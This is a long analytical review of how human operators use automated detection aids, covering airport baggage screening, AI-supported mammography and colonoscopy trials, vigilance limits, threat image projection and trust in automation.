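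When the mark was correct, however, participants missed more cancers with the final check (11%) than with immediate marks (6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change an answer they had already given. Whether the final check is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the aid marks the wrong place. A detector with an 86% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate would mark only a harmless object in about 3% of bags with an explosive. If the effect in Kunar's experiment carried over, screeners would find 5 percentage points fewer of the correctly marked explosives, which would lower the overall hit rate by about 4 points. Even if the final check took screeners from finding none of the explosives in bags with a misplaced mark to finding all of them, it would raise the hit rate by only about 3 points.

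Kunar recommends the final check for all clinical settings, and US rules already required readers who used such software to view the mammogram alone first. Her results support this for an aid that often marks the wrong place, but they are little reason for an airport with a good explosives detector to delay showing the detector's frames. People may also search less carefully if they know a check will follow. In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, which Kunar describes, people covered less of the image on their first look when they expected marks afterwards. Kunar's own participants didn't miss significantly more of the unmarked cancers with the final check, so a less careful first look may have little effect on detection, at least over a two-hour session.

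### Yes/no alarms and graded alarms

A yes/no alarm doesn't show how strong the detector's evidence is, which limits how much even an ideal operator can gain from it. A likelihood alarm conveys some of that information by using several messages. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared the two in a simulated metro checkpoint, where students searched coloured X-ray images of bags for guns, knives, scissors and cutters. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Both formats put a red rectangle around any item the aid detected.

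The two formats divide the same evidence differently. The table shows the expected messages from the 80% aid for 100 bags, 30 of which contain a target. The last two columns follow from these counts.

| Format and message | Bags with a target | Harmless bags | Probability of a target | Odds of a target multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no: "Danger" | 24 | 14 | 63% | 4.0 |
| Yes/no: "Safe" | 6 | 56 | 10% | 0.25 |
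| Graded: "Danger" | 17 | 5 | 77% | 7.9 |
| Graded: "Warning" | 7 | 9 | 44% | 1.8 |
| Graded: "Possible safe" | 4 | 16 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Graded: "Safe" | 2 | 40 | 5% | 0.12 |

An operator with the graded alarm can use four criteria instead of two. "Danger" justifies a much more lenient criterion than an ungraded alarm does, while "Warning" is weak evidence, so the operator should decide mostly from what they see.

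At 2% prevalence, the same "Danger" message would be right about 14% of the time and "Warning" about 4%, compared with 8% for the yes/no alarm. This could help with the cry-wolf effect, because some alarms would deserve more trust. But screeners might then dismiss nearly every "Warning", and 7 of the 24 targets the aid detects get only a "Warning". Searching a bag after a "Warning" would still be worthwhile if missing a threat is more than 27 times as bad as a needless search.

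Zhou's results were less favourable to grading than this reasoning suggests. Performance did not differ significantly between the formats when the aid was right 70% or 80% of the time. At 90%, participants with the yes/no alarm reached a d' of about 2.8, but those with the graded alarm reached only 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56. Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit less reliable aids and that a very reliable aid should give a plain yes or no.

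The experiment is too small to support that rule. It has 18 usable datasets, six in each reliability group, and each participant saw only about 30 targets in each format. Zhou recruited 21 students but explains the exclusion of only one, whose accuracy was below the aid's. Excluding people for that reason is risky in a study of how well people use an aid, because overruling good advice is one of the failures it should measure. In a group of six, adding or removing one person can change the result considerably.

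Zhou's explanation is that fine distinctions lose their value when the aid is almost always right. In theory, they should be worth slightly more with a good aid, though never very much. Zhou estimates that participants would have had a d' of about 2 without help, although the experiment had no unaided condition. The formulas for combining two detectors limit such a person to 3.0 with a yes/no alarm from the best aid, and 3.25 if the aid passed on all its evidence. With the worst aid, the limits are 2.1 and 2.3. The loss of almost a full unit of d' at 90% therefore can't be due to missing information. The additional messages may have confused participants, as Zhou also suggests, or the difference may be partly chance.

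If the estimate of 2 is right, the 70% aid didn't help either. Zhou reports that participants with the yes/no alarm did about 70% better than this aid alone, but that is a d' of only 1.8, slightly below the 2 estimated for participants working without an aid.

The experiment also included a third format, which Zhou calls automated decision and airports call alarm-only viewing. The software hid the images it judged safe, and participants checked only the rest. Zhou left this format out of the sensitivity comparison because participants decided about only some of the images.

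Grading the advice does not seem to be an easy way to make people use an aid better. Bartlett and McCarley's participants saw the strength of the aid's evidence as a number, and they also made no visible use of it. A designer could avoid messages and numbers by grading the highlighting, with a bright frame for strong evidence and a faint one for weak evidence. A faint frame should attract less attention, so a false alarm would interfere less with the search of the rest of the image. But correct alarms based on weak evidence would also be easier to overlook, and those may mark the targets people most need help with.

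### What a ranking changes before the operator looks

A frame or an alarm gives advice about an image that the operator is already examining. A risk score can have an effect earlier, by determining how much human time each item gets. If software scores every item, managers can put high-risk items at the front of the queue, or have two people examine them and only one person examine the others.

An operator who knows an item's score also has an idea of how likely it is to contain a target before looking. Target prevalence strongly affects visual search. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that Kunar describes, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to require more evidence before reporting one. Ranking splits items into groups with different prevalences, so it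 should make people search high-risk items more thoroughly and report targets in them on less evidence, and do the reverse with low-risk items.

An ideal operator would also adjust the criterion for reporting a target to how common targets are. But shorter searches of low-risk items are useful only if the score is accurate, because the operator will spend less time searching for any target that the software scores as low-risk.

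### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest test of this idea is a breast screening trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). It randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) is an interim safety analysis of the first 80,000 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers the cancers found in the whole trial.

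In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1–9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score in their worklist and on the image monitor before they began reading. For scores of 8–10, the software also marked suspicious areas and scored each from 1 to 98, but readers were to switch these marks on only at the end of their reading. Readers were also told to call every woman in the top 1% of risk back for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

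The software sorted the examinations very effectively, as the interim figures for the AI group show.

| Risk score | Radiologists per examination | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The odds of a detected cancer were about 400 times as high with a score of 10 as with a score of 1–7. Standard double reading in the trial had a d' of about 2.8, calculated from its sensitivity and specificity. For a reader with that d', this difference in odds would justify criteria about 2.1 standard deviations apart for the two score groups, if the software and the reader made independent errors. Both use the same mammogram, so the right gap is probably smaller.

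The MASAI researchers wanted this kind of influence, which worries most teams that introduce software into screening. Hernström and colleagues call it a "beneficial bias". They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the trial's latest publication, adds data on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These are the nearest thing to a count of missed targets, which airports can't obtain for real bombs.

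| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (hit rate) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (harmless cases cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

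AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and almost the same number of healthy women had to return for tests. The ratio of interval cancers between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65–1.18), which was not a statistically significant difference. The upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met the trial's requirement of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11, while screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. Standard screening might have found the remaining extra cancers in the next round, and earlier treatment could then help the women. Some might never have caused harm. Each extra cancer raises sensitivity in either case, so the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the medical benefit. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and the AI group did not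 have more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts.

The number of readings fell largely because the MASAI researchers chose to use a second reader only for a score of 10. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the literature from 2015 to 2025, makes the general point that whoever sets the threshold determines the workload saved. The MASAI researchers counted readings instead of measuring time. Lång and colleagues estimated that the interim saving would amount to 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 examinations an hour in both groups. If readers spent longer on high-risk cases, the saving was smaller.

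### Why the trial can't isolate the readers' judgement

MASAI compared two complete workflows. The AI group differed from the other in its risk scores, its marks, the number of readers and the instruction about the top 1%, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The marks might account for most of the extra cancers found, and the early score might have added nothing or even done some harm.

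Lång and colleagues argue that the scores and marks did not seem to cause a harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate was the same in both groups. This is weak evidence, because a drop in false alarms at low scores, which the researchers had hoped for, could have offset a rise at high scores. Automation bias could also make readers overlook cancers because the score was low. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, the same software version gave a score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers. The rest would have gone to a single reader who knew that the software had rated the risk lower.

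The researchers could learn more by having the software score the mammograms of the women in the standard group, which it never did. They could then compare recalls and detected cancers at each level of risk between readers who knew the score and readers who didn't. The groups would still differ in the number of readers and the marks. An experiment to isolate the effect of the score would have to give the same images to similar readers and vary only whether the score is shown.

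Other trials have hidden the score from the readers. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists first read each examination without seeing the software's result, so it could not influence that reading. Any examination above a set score then went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had found it suspicious, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Hernström and colleagues note that two earlier studies, one Swedish and one Hungarian, found only 4–5% more cancers with AI than with double reading. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come partly from giving readers the AI information while they read. This explanation remains a guess, because the studies also used different software and populations.

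Readers were told to recall women whose examinations ranked in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. In the interim analysis, 136 of the 189 women recalled from this group had cancer. Hernström and colleagues see the low recall rate as proof that radiologists should keep the final decision, since the readers spared many healthy women further tests. To judge those dismissals properly, one would also need to know how many of the women who were not recalled turned out to have cancer.

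An airport could copy the division of labour by sending high-risk images to two screeners and the rest to one. It would have less freedom to change the order in which images are read, because passengers are waiting for their bags, whereas mammograms can wait in a worklist. Unlike tumours, attackers might also learn what earns a low score and pack their bags so that only one screener sees the image. An airport could counter this by sending some low-scoring images to a second screener at random, and by hiding test threats among low-scoring images to measure how many the first screener misses.

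## Do aids keep operators alert over long shifts?

An aid is of little use to a screener who has stopped looking carefully, and European rules assume that screeners can look carefully for about 20 minutes. Supporters of automatic detection hope it will help screeners concentrate by showing them fewer, more suspicious images, which makes the work less tedious. But long sessions are only one reason people miss threats, and probably not the main one.

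### Time on task, rare targets and lost skill

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, and the vigilance decrement is the decline in detection over time. Norman Mackworth measured it in 1948 with Royal Air Force radar operators, who watched a hand move round a dial and had to report occasional jumps. They began to miss more jumps after 10–15 minutes, and a short break restored their performance (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015, *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, Sandia National Laboratories). As tasks like this continue, people typically report fewer signals, raise more false alarms and respond more slowly. Their sensitivity (d') falls, and their criterion often becomes stricter.

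Even people who are fresh miss more targets when targets are rare, as in the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues mentioned earlier. False alarms usually fall at the same time, which points to a stricter criterion. By the criterion formula given earlier, an operator with a d' of 1.5 should become stricter by ln 49 / 1.5, or 2.6 standard deviations, when prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, if misses and false alarms matter as much as before. The operator would still distinguish threats from harmless items equally well, but would flag fewer of both.

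Skill loss takes much longer to develop. An operator who has relied on an aid for months may get worse at finding targets without it. That would lower unaided d', and a ten-minute break would not restore it.

| Problem | Develops over | Effect on d' | Effect on the criterion | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic vigilance decrement | Minutes | Falls | Often stricter | Breaks |
| Rare targets | Minutes of experience with the new prevalence | Little or none | Stricter | More targets |
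| Skill loss | Months or years | Falls when the aid is absent | No fixed direction | Practice without the aid |

### Where the 20-minute rule comes from

EU law lets screeners inspect X-ray images for 20 minutes at a time. They then take a 10-minute break or rotate to another position, such as the search table. Researchers have not found a baggage screening study on which this limit was based. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) suggests that it probably came from classic vigilance research, citing a conversation with an airport security expert. American officers worked 30 minutes at the monitor, with about an hour between sessions. Speed and colleagues could not establish where that limit came from either.

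The question matters more now that some airports have screeners view images in a separate room. The room is quieter than the checkpoint, but screeners have to walk between the two at every rotation, so these airports would like longer sessions.

Findings from classic vigilance tasks may not apply well to baggage screening. In the 42 vigilance studies that See and colleagues pooled in 1995, no signal lasted longer than 1.5 seconds, so somebody who looked away could miss it. But the image of a bag stays on the monitor until the screener decides. Screeners must also make a decision about every image, and they find forbidden liquids often enough to break the monotony.

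The pattern of errors also seems to differ. In 2007, Ghylin and colleagues had screeners inspect simulated bags for four hours. From the first hour to the fourth, hit and false alarm rates fell and responses became faster, but sensitivity did not change significantly. In 2020, Rubinstein proposed as an explanation that people save effort by changing how they respond, without losing their ability to tell targets from harmless items.

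### An hour without a break

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested shorter intervals with 71 professional screeners. Each screener took a one-hour test twice, three to five weeks apart. A gun, knife or bomb appeared in an eighth of the images in one test and in half of the images in the other. One group rested for 10 minutes after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked without a break.

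Neither group got worse, and sensitivity, measured as d_a, rose slightly from the first 20 minutes to the second, perhaps because the screeners were still warming up. Breaks had no effect on hit rate or false alarm rate, but screeners who worked without them reported more distress.

The screeners' criterion did shift after the first 20 minutes, becoming more lenient at high prevalence and stricter at low prevalence, and then did not change again. The researchers had told the screeners how common targets would be, but they adjusted fully only after experiencing it. At work, the shift towards a stricter criterion could easily be mistaken for fatigue. A screener who sees no threat in the first 20 minutes of a session and then overlooks a knife may simply have got used to seeing none.

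The apparent effect of target prevalence on sensitivity depends on the measure used. The ordinary d' was higher when targets were rare, which would mean that screeners get both faster and better at the task when there is less to find. Buser considers this implausible and prefers d_a with a slope of 0.65. She estimated that slope by comparing the same screeners at the two prevalences, so her data can't independently prove that prevalence doesn't affect sensitivity. But the slope is close to the 0.6 from earlier studies, and the finding that performance held up over the hour doesn't depend on this comparison.

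A prevalence of one in eight is still far higher than at any checkpoint, and a missed bomb in a laboratory harms nobody. The researchers treated the result as grounds for a trial at a real airport.

### Four months at an airport

In the field study, 22 screeners in a remote room could inspect images for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they felt tired. Another 19 kept to the 20-minute rule. Buser analysed 1,170 sessions from the 60-minute group, which included about 250,000 images and just over 6,000 projected test threats.

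The hit rate stayed stable over the session at low and average workloads, which covered 85% of the images, but fell with time when screeners handled many images per minute. (The sign of the thesis's printed coefficient for this interaction would imply the opposite, but the text consistently describes a fall at high load.) An Australian study by Meuter and Lacherez (2016) had found a similar pattern in sessions of up to 30 minutes. The hit rate dropped by about two percentage points, and only when screeners viewed more than 5.4 images per minute, or one every 11 seconds.

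The longer group also rejected slightly fewer bags and decided faster as sessions went on, which is consistent with a stricter criterion. But the system counted every rejected bag, including those with a forbidden bottle of water, so nobody can calculate a false alarm rate or d' from these data.

Screeners could choose when to stop, which makes the result look better than it would under a fixed schedule. Sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so the data for minute 50 come mostly from people who still felt fit that day. Afterwards, the screeners said the ideal session was about 32 minutes and that continuing became hard after about 39. They reported no more distress than the control group and more engagement, possibly because they enjoyed controlling their own time.

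Differences between screeners explained 9.9% of the variation in whether they found a test threat, while time on task, workload, time of day and the date together explained 1.8%.

The evidence therefore gives little support to a limit of exactly 20 minutes. Buser suggests that 30–40 minutes would suit most screeners, ideally with the option to stop after 20. That seems reasonable for remote rooms at a moderate pace, but the study covers only one airport and doesn't show that a compulsory 40 minutes beside a noisy belt would be safe. Limiting the number of images per minute may prevent more missed threats than shortening sessions.

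The Sandia researchers designed a much larger test for the TSA. About 240 officers from six airports were to inspect bags for two hours without a break, while the researchers tracked their eyes and measured their performance in five-minute intervals. This could show when performance starts to fall and whether some people sustain it longer than others. The 2015 paper describes the design but contains no results. Earlier findings from the TSA's own setting are sensitive, and Speed and colleagues disclose only that they were mixed.

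### An aid under time pressure

If pace does more harm than duration, an aid might help most when the queue is long. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested this with 45 novices. Participants saw a greyscale X-ray image for a fifth of a second, then explored it through a small window they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it each person uncovered. One group had 10 seconds per image and the other had five. Both groups worked half of the time with an aid that classified each image as a whole without marking a location. The aid was right 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one miss in every 60 images.

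Halving the time per image reduced accuracy from 90% to 84% and cut sensitivity (d_a) by nearly a third, from 2.81 to 1.96. Participants also became less willing to report a weapon (a stricter criterion), so most of the additional errors were missed weapons. Buser's screeners, by contrast, kept their sensitivity for an hour.

The aid didn't fix this. Participants were slightly less accurate with it (86%) than without it (88%). Their sensitivity was about the same, and their criterion became more lenient, as expected with an aid that raises many false alarms. They also gave up sooner on images without a target and uncovered less of them. Stopping earlier because the aid has already given a verdict saves effort, which may be welcome in a long shift, but it doesn't make the operator more alert.

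Rieger and colleagues argue that participants were right not to depend on the aid too much, since they did better without it. This is true of the group given 10 seconds, but the group given 5 seconds had a sensitivity of 1.96, compared with the aid's 2.59, and would have done better by obeying it. In earlier experiments by Rice and colleagues, people under extreme time pressure did follow a good aid more closely, which partly made up for the lack of time. Five seconds may not have been short enough to make participants do the same.

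In each half of the session, 70% of the weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image. Participants given 10 seconds found weapons equally often everywhere. Those given five seconds found about 5 percentage points fewer when the weapon was outside that quarter. Hurried screeners may likewise look first where they have found things before, and an attacker could exploit that by choosing an unusual place. A frame around part of the image might counteract this habit by drawing the eye elsewhere, but the aid in this experiment did not include one.

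The session took about an hour, but the researchers did not analyse how performance changed during it. The participants had no experience as screeners, and the mouse window removed the peripheral vision that people normally use to guide a search. The results show how haste affects a search but provide little evidence about fatigue.

### Fewer images with more targets

Alarm-only viewing changes the work more. In the earlier example of 1,000 bags with 20 explosives, the screener would view only the 213 images with an alarm, and the share of viewed images containing an explosive would rise from 2% to 8%.

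For a rough estimate, suppose that screeners miss 30% of targets at 2% prevalence and 16% at 8%, the rates that Wolfe and colleagues found at 1% and 10%. A screener who views all 1,000 images without an aid then finds 14 of the 20 explosives. A screener who views only the alarms also finds 14, which is 84% of the 17 that the detector marks. Viewing only the alarms therefore cuts the viewing to about a fifth but doesn't improve security, because the screener's higher hit rate only makes up for the three explosives that the detector misses.

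The benefit of having airport screeners view images that the detector has cleared depends on the threat. In the 2025 experiment on miscues, screeners found at least 60% of the complete bombs that the detector had left unmarked. In the 2022 experiment, the bombs were inside electronic devices, and screeners missed most of the unmarked ones. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to too much reliance on the detector.

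Laboratory experiments support the claim that people report more targets when targets are more common. Buser's screeners had more hits but also more false alarms when targets were common, and prevalence did not affect how their sensitivity changed over the hour. Alarm-only viewing may therefore make screeners more likely to report threats but no better at recognising them. The aid's many false alarms could also make screeners less likely to report threats, if the cry-wolf effect leads them to dismiss what they see.

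None of these experiments tested whether screeners who view only alarms stay more attentive over a shift. Neither Zhou's metro study nor the vendor's announcement about the Nashville trial provides that evidence. Real bombs would also remain extremely rare, even among the alarms, so most of the targets that keep a screener in practice would still have to come from tests.

### Bainbridge's argument

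In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why removing most of a person's work can make the remaining work harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where computers had taken over routine control and operators monitored them. She argued that designers automate the tasks they understand well enough and leave people an arbitrary collection of the rest. Operators must also step in when the automation fails, which tends to happen in unusual and difficult conditions.

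People are poor at watching a process in which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's research for her view that even motivated people can't stay attentive to one for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose skills they don't use. Someone who used to run a plant by hand and now monitors it slowly becomes an inexperienced operator, and newcomers never gain the experience at all. A very reliable system may therefore require the most training, because it gives people the fewest chances to practise.

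The argument applies more to checkpoints with alarm-only viewing than to those with on-screen alarm resolution. With on-screen alarm resolution, screeners still search every image, so they keep practising and always have something to do. With alarm-only viewing, they get practice at judging objects the software has flagged, but seldom search a bag from scratch. If the software fails on a busy morning, screeners must search every image unaided at full speed, which new screeners may never have done outside training.

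### What happens to skill when the aid is gone

Bainbridge reasoned from experience in industry and had no measurements of skill before and after automation. Some now exist for colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible polyps on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The software clearly helps while it is on. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that it raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in one randomised trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another.

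A 2025 study that Sánchez reviews measured how often doctors found adenomas in examinations without the aid. After the doctors began using the aid routinely, that rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The aid may have caused this drop of about a fifth.

The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the aid, so something else may have changed between the periods. Sánchez considers the result a signal that needs testing. The most obvious alternative explanation is a change in the mix of patients, because some are far more likely to have growths than others. In Norwegian data from unaided examinations, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 55% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 15% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If 15% of a clinic's patients shifted from the first group to the second, its overall rate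 would drop by six points even if the doctors' skill stayed the same. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they have recorded them.

The Norwegian figures come from *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the aid, then with it, and then without it again.

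| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The aid helped only the less experienced doctors. Neither group's unaided detection differed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors showed no clear lasting gain after adjustment for differences between patients (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79–1.34), although the unadjusted results suggest that they kept part of it.

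For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The fall in the 2025 study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside that range. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a loss of that size, but not against a smaller one, although the two studies counted different growths. The experienced doctors also got no benefit from the aid, so they may never have come to depend on it. Among the less experienced doctors, a further year of practice could have hidden some loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. This trial had no separate control group either.

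Routine use of an aid may therefore erode unaided skill, but nobody has shown convincingly that it does. The loss would matter only when the aid is off or misses something. The only related result for screeners in the studies discussed here suggests the opposite. Goh's students searched better after practising with an aid, though they were beginners and used it briefly. Airports that introduce shape detectors could learn more by regularly testing the same screeners without the frames.

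### What threat image projection can do

Threat image projection (TIP) gives screeners practice at finding threats, which are rare in ordinary work, by inserting stored pictures of them into the images of real bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately reveals whether it had inserted one. If it had, it removes the picture and has the screener inspect the real bag again. Ordinary work rarely provides such immediate feedback.

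Inserting test threats probably makes screeners more willing to report a threat, because prevalence strongly affects how much evidence people need before reporting one. But test threats appear in only 1–4% of images, and people still miss many targets when targets are that rare. Showing test threats more often should produce more hits, along with more needless searches and interruptions.

TIP is also the main way to measure screeners at work. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many threats a screener must see before the hit rate means anything. Reliability is the share of the variation between scores that reflects real differences between people. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long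 has

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

This formula fitted the airport's data well. In the first half-year, 93 test threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. A reliability of 0.9 is preferable when a poor score has consequences for the individual, and it required 357 test threats. The average screener saw 345 in six months. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 test threats and 0.9 required 728, which was more than any screener saw. The average hit rate had risen to around 90%, so the scores were too close together to separate good screeners from very good ones. Either the screeners had improved or they had learned to recognise the test images.

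TIP projects too few threats in a single session to show whether a screener is tired. At this airport, it projected threats into 2.9% of images, so a session of 120 images contained three or four. A screener who misses two of them may be tired or may have had two difficult images. Only data pooled from many sessions, as in the field study, can show an effect of time on task.

The scores reflect real ability. The researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests and found that screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, a smaller share than in TIP, so a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats. One reason is that the system places pictures of threats at random. Screeners in another study thought that about a third of TIP images looked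 unrealistic, and some may notice that an image looks artificial before they recognise the weapon. The correlation also doesn't show that TIP makes screeners better at finding real threats. Showing that would require a comparison with screeners who work without it.

Most threat image projection (TIP) systems don't record a false alarm rate, so screeners can raise their scores by rejecting more bags. Newer systems can insert complete images of prepared bags, some with a threat and some without, so sensitivity and criterion can be calculated separately. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it projected nothing. Covert tests remind them that a suspicious object can be real.

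The scanners in this study had no automatic explosives detection, so the results describe unaided screeners. If its scanners do have a detector, an airport must also decide whether to put a red frame around projected bombs. Framing all of them tests whether screeners accept correct alarms, while framing none tests whether they still search for themselves. To measure both, the airport must use framed and unframed threats in known proportions and report the two hit rates separately.

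## Does trust in the aid predict how operators use it?

Researchers have tested whether trust predicts use by comparing how people rate an aid with how they respond to its advice, and most have found only a weak link. The question matters because, if screeners dismiss true alarms out of distrust for the detector, an airport could use a questionnaire to predict compliance and could improve it by building trust.

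### An attitude rather than a behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. It describes a sequence in which beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes what the person intends to do, and the intention leads to behaviour. Compliance and reliance are behaviours, so other influences can intervene between trust and either of them. For example, a long queue may lead a screener to clear a bag that the detector flagged, even if the screener trusts the detector.

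Calibration is how closely trust matches what the aid can do. Trust that exceeds the aid's abilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. For distrust, they mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

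Calibrated trust is harder to define for an alarm system. With the 86%/20% detector at 2% prevalence, an alarm is right 8% of the time, but silence is right more than 99% of the time. A screener with perfectly calibrated trust would doubt nearly every alarm and believe nearly every silence, so a single rating of trust in the system has no correct value. Given the consequences of a miss discussed earlier, she should still send bags that trigger an alarm to be searched. Low trust in alarms can therefore be appropriate even when the screener should comply with all of them.

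### Three ways to measure it

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) mentions a literature review that counted more than 30 measures, including physiological ones. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) found that even two questionnaires on trust in automation measured different constructs. A rating of 4 out of 7 also can't show whether trust is calibrated, since nobody knows what percentage of correct alarms corresponds to a 4. If operators instead estimated the percentage of alarms that are correct, researchers could compare their estimates with the actual percentage.

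A second approach counts how often operators agree with the aid. This depends heavily on skill, because someone who finds most targets unaided will agree with most true alarms even if they ignore the aid. A third approach measures how far the operator's criterion shifts when the aid raises an alarm and when it does not, which separates the aid's influence from the operator's ability to see the target. But the best shift also depends on the operator's sensitivity, so this is not a pure measure of trust either.

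### Screeners and students with the same aid

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students, after excluding a 31st student for poor performance. Everyone searched 265 greyscale images for guns and knives, and half of the images contained one. Half of each group had an aid and could switch between its three levels of support at any time. Level 1 gave no help, level 2 put a frame around the whole bag, and level 3 put a frame around the suspicious object.

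The aid was right 75% of the time. It always gave an alert when there was a target, but it also raised false alarms and sometimes framed the wrong object in a bag that contained a weapon. Participants knew only that it might sometimes fail.

| | Screeners, no aid | Screeners, aid | Students, no aid | Students, aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
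| Targets marked in the right place | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Self-confidence (1–10) | 7.7 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Support level used (1–3) | – | 2.2 | – | 2.7 |
| Trust (1–7) | – | 4.27 | – | 3.95 |
| Compliance | – | 76% | – | 58% |
| Reliance | – | 96% | – | 88% |

The aid improved the students' sensitivity but made no clear difference to the screeners', although the difference between the two groups' gains was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Both groups became more lenient when using the aid. The paper's results are clear on this, although its discussion states the opposite. The groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the aid or in the level of support they chose.

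Screeners complied and relied more than students did, despite similar trust. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experienced screeners could judge the aid's reliability better, since they complied with 76% of alarms from an aid that was right 75% of the time. Skill alone is a simpler explanation. The sensitivity and criterion of the unaided groups imply that, without the aid, screeners reported about 76% of targets and 6% of harmless bags, and students 48% and 11%. If the aid's two kinds of error were equally common, about 80% of its alarms were on bags with a target. Screeners who ignored the aid would then have been counted as complying with 62% of its alarms, and students with 41%. That gap of 21 points is larger than the 18 points in the experiment. Ignoring the aid would also have produced reliance of 94% for screeners and 89% for students, close to the observed figures.

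Despite their low self-confidence, the students did not follow the aid closely enough. Its frame would have been on the right object for about 75% of targets, but students with the aid marked only 57% correctly. They would have found more weapons by choosing level 3 and clicking on whatever the frame marked.

Students who trusted the aid more also complied with it more (r = 0.56). Trust and compliance were not linked among screeners (r = −0.06), and trust was unrelated to reliance in both groups. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The calculations included only 15 students and 12 screeners; three other screeners with an aid were left out because they had worked entirely without its help. With so few people, the students' true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.83.

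### An experiment on trust, self-confidence and feedback

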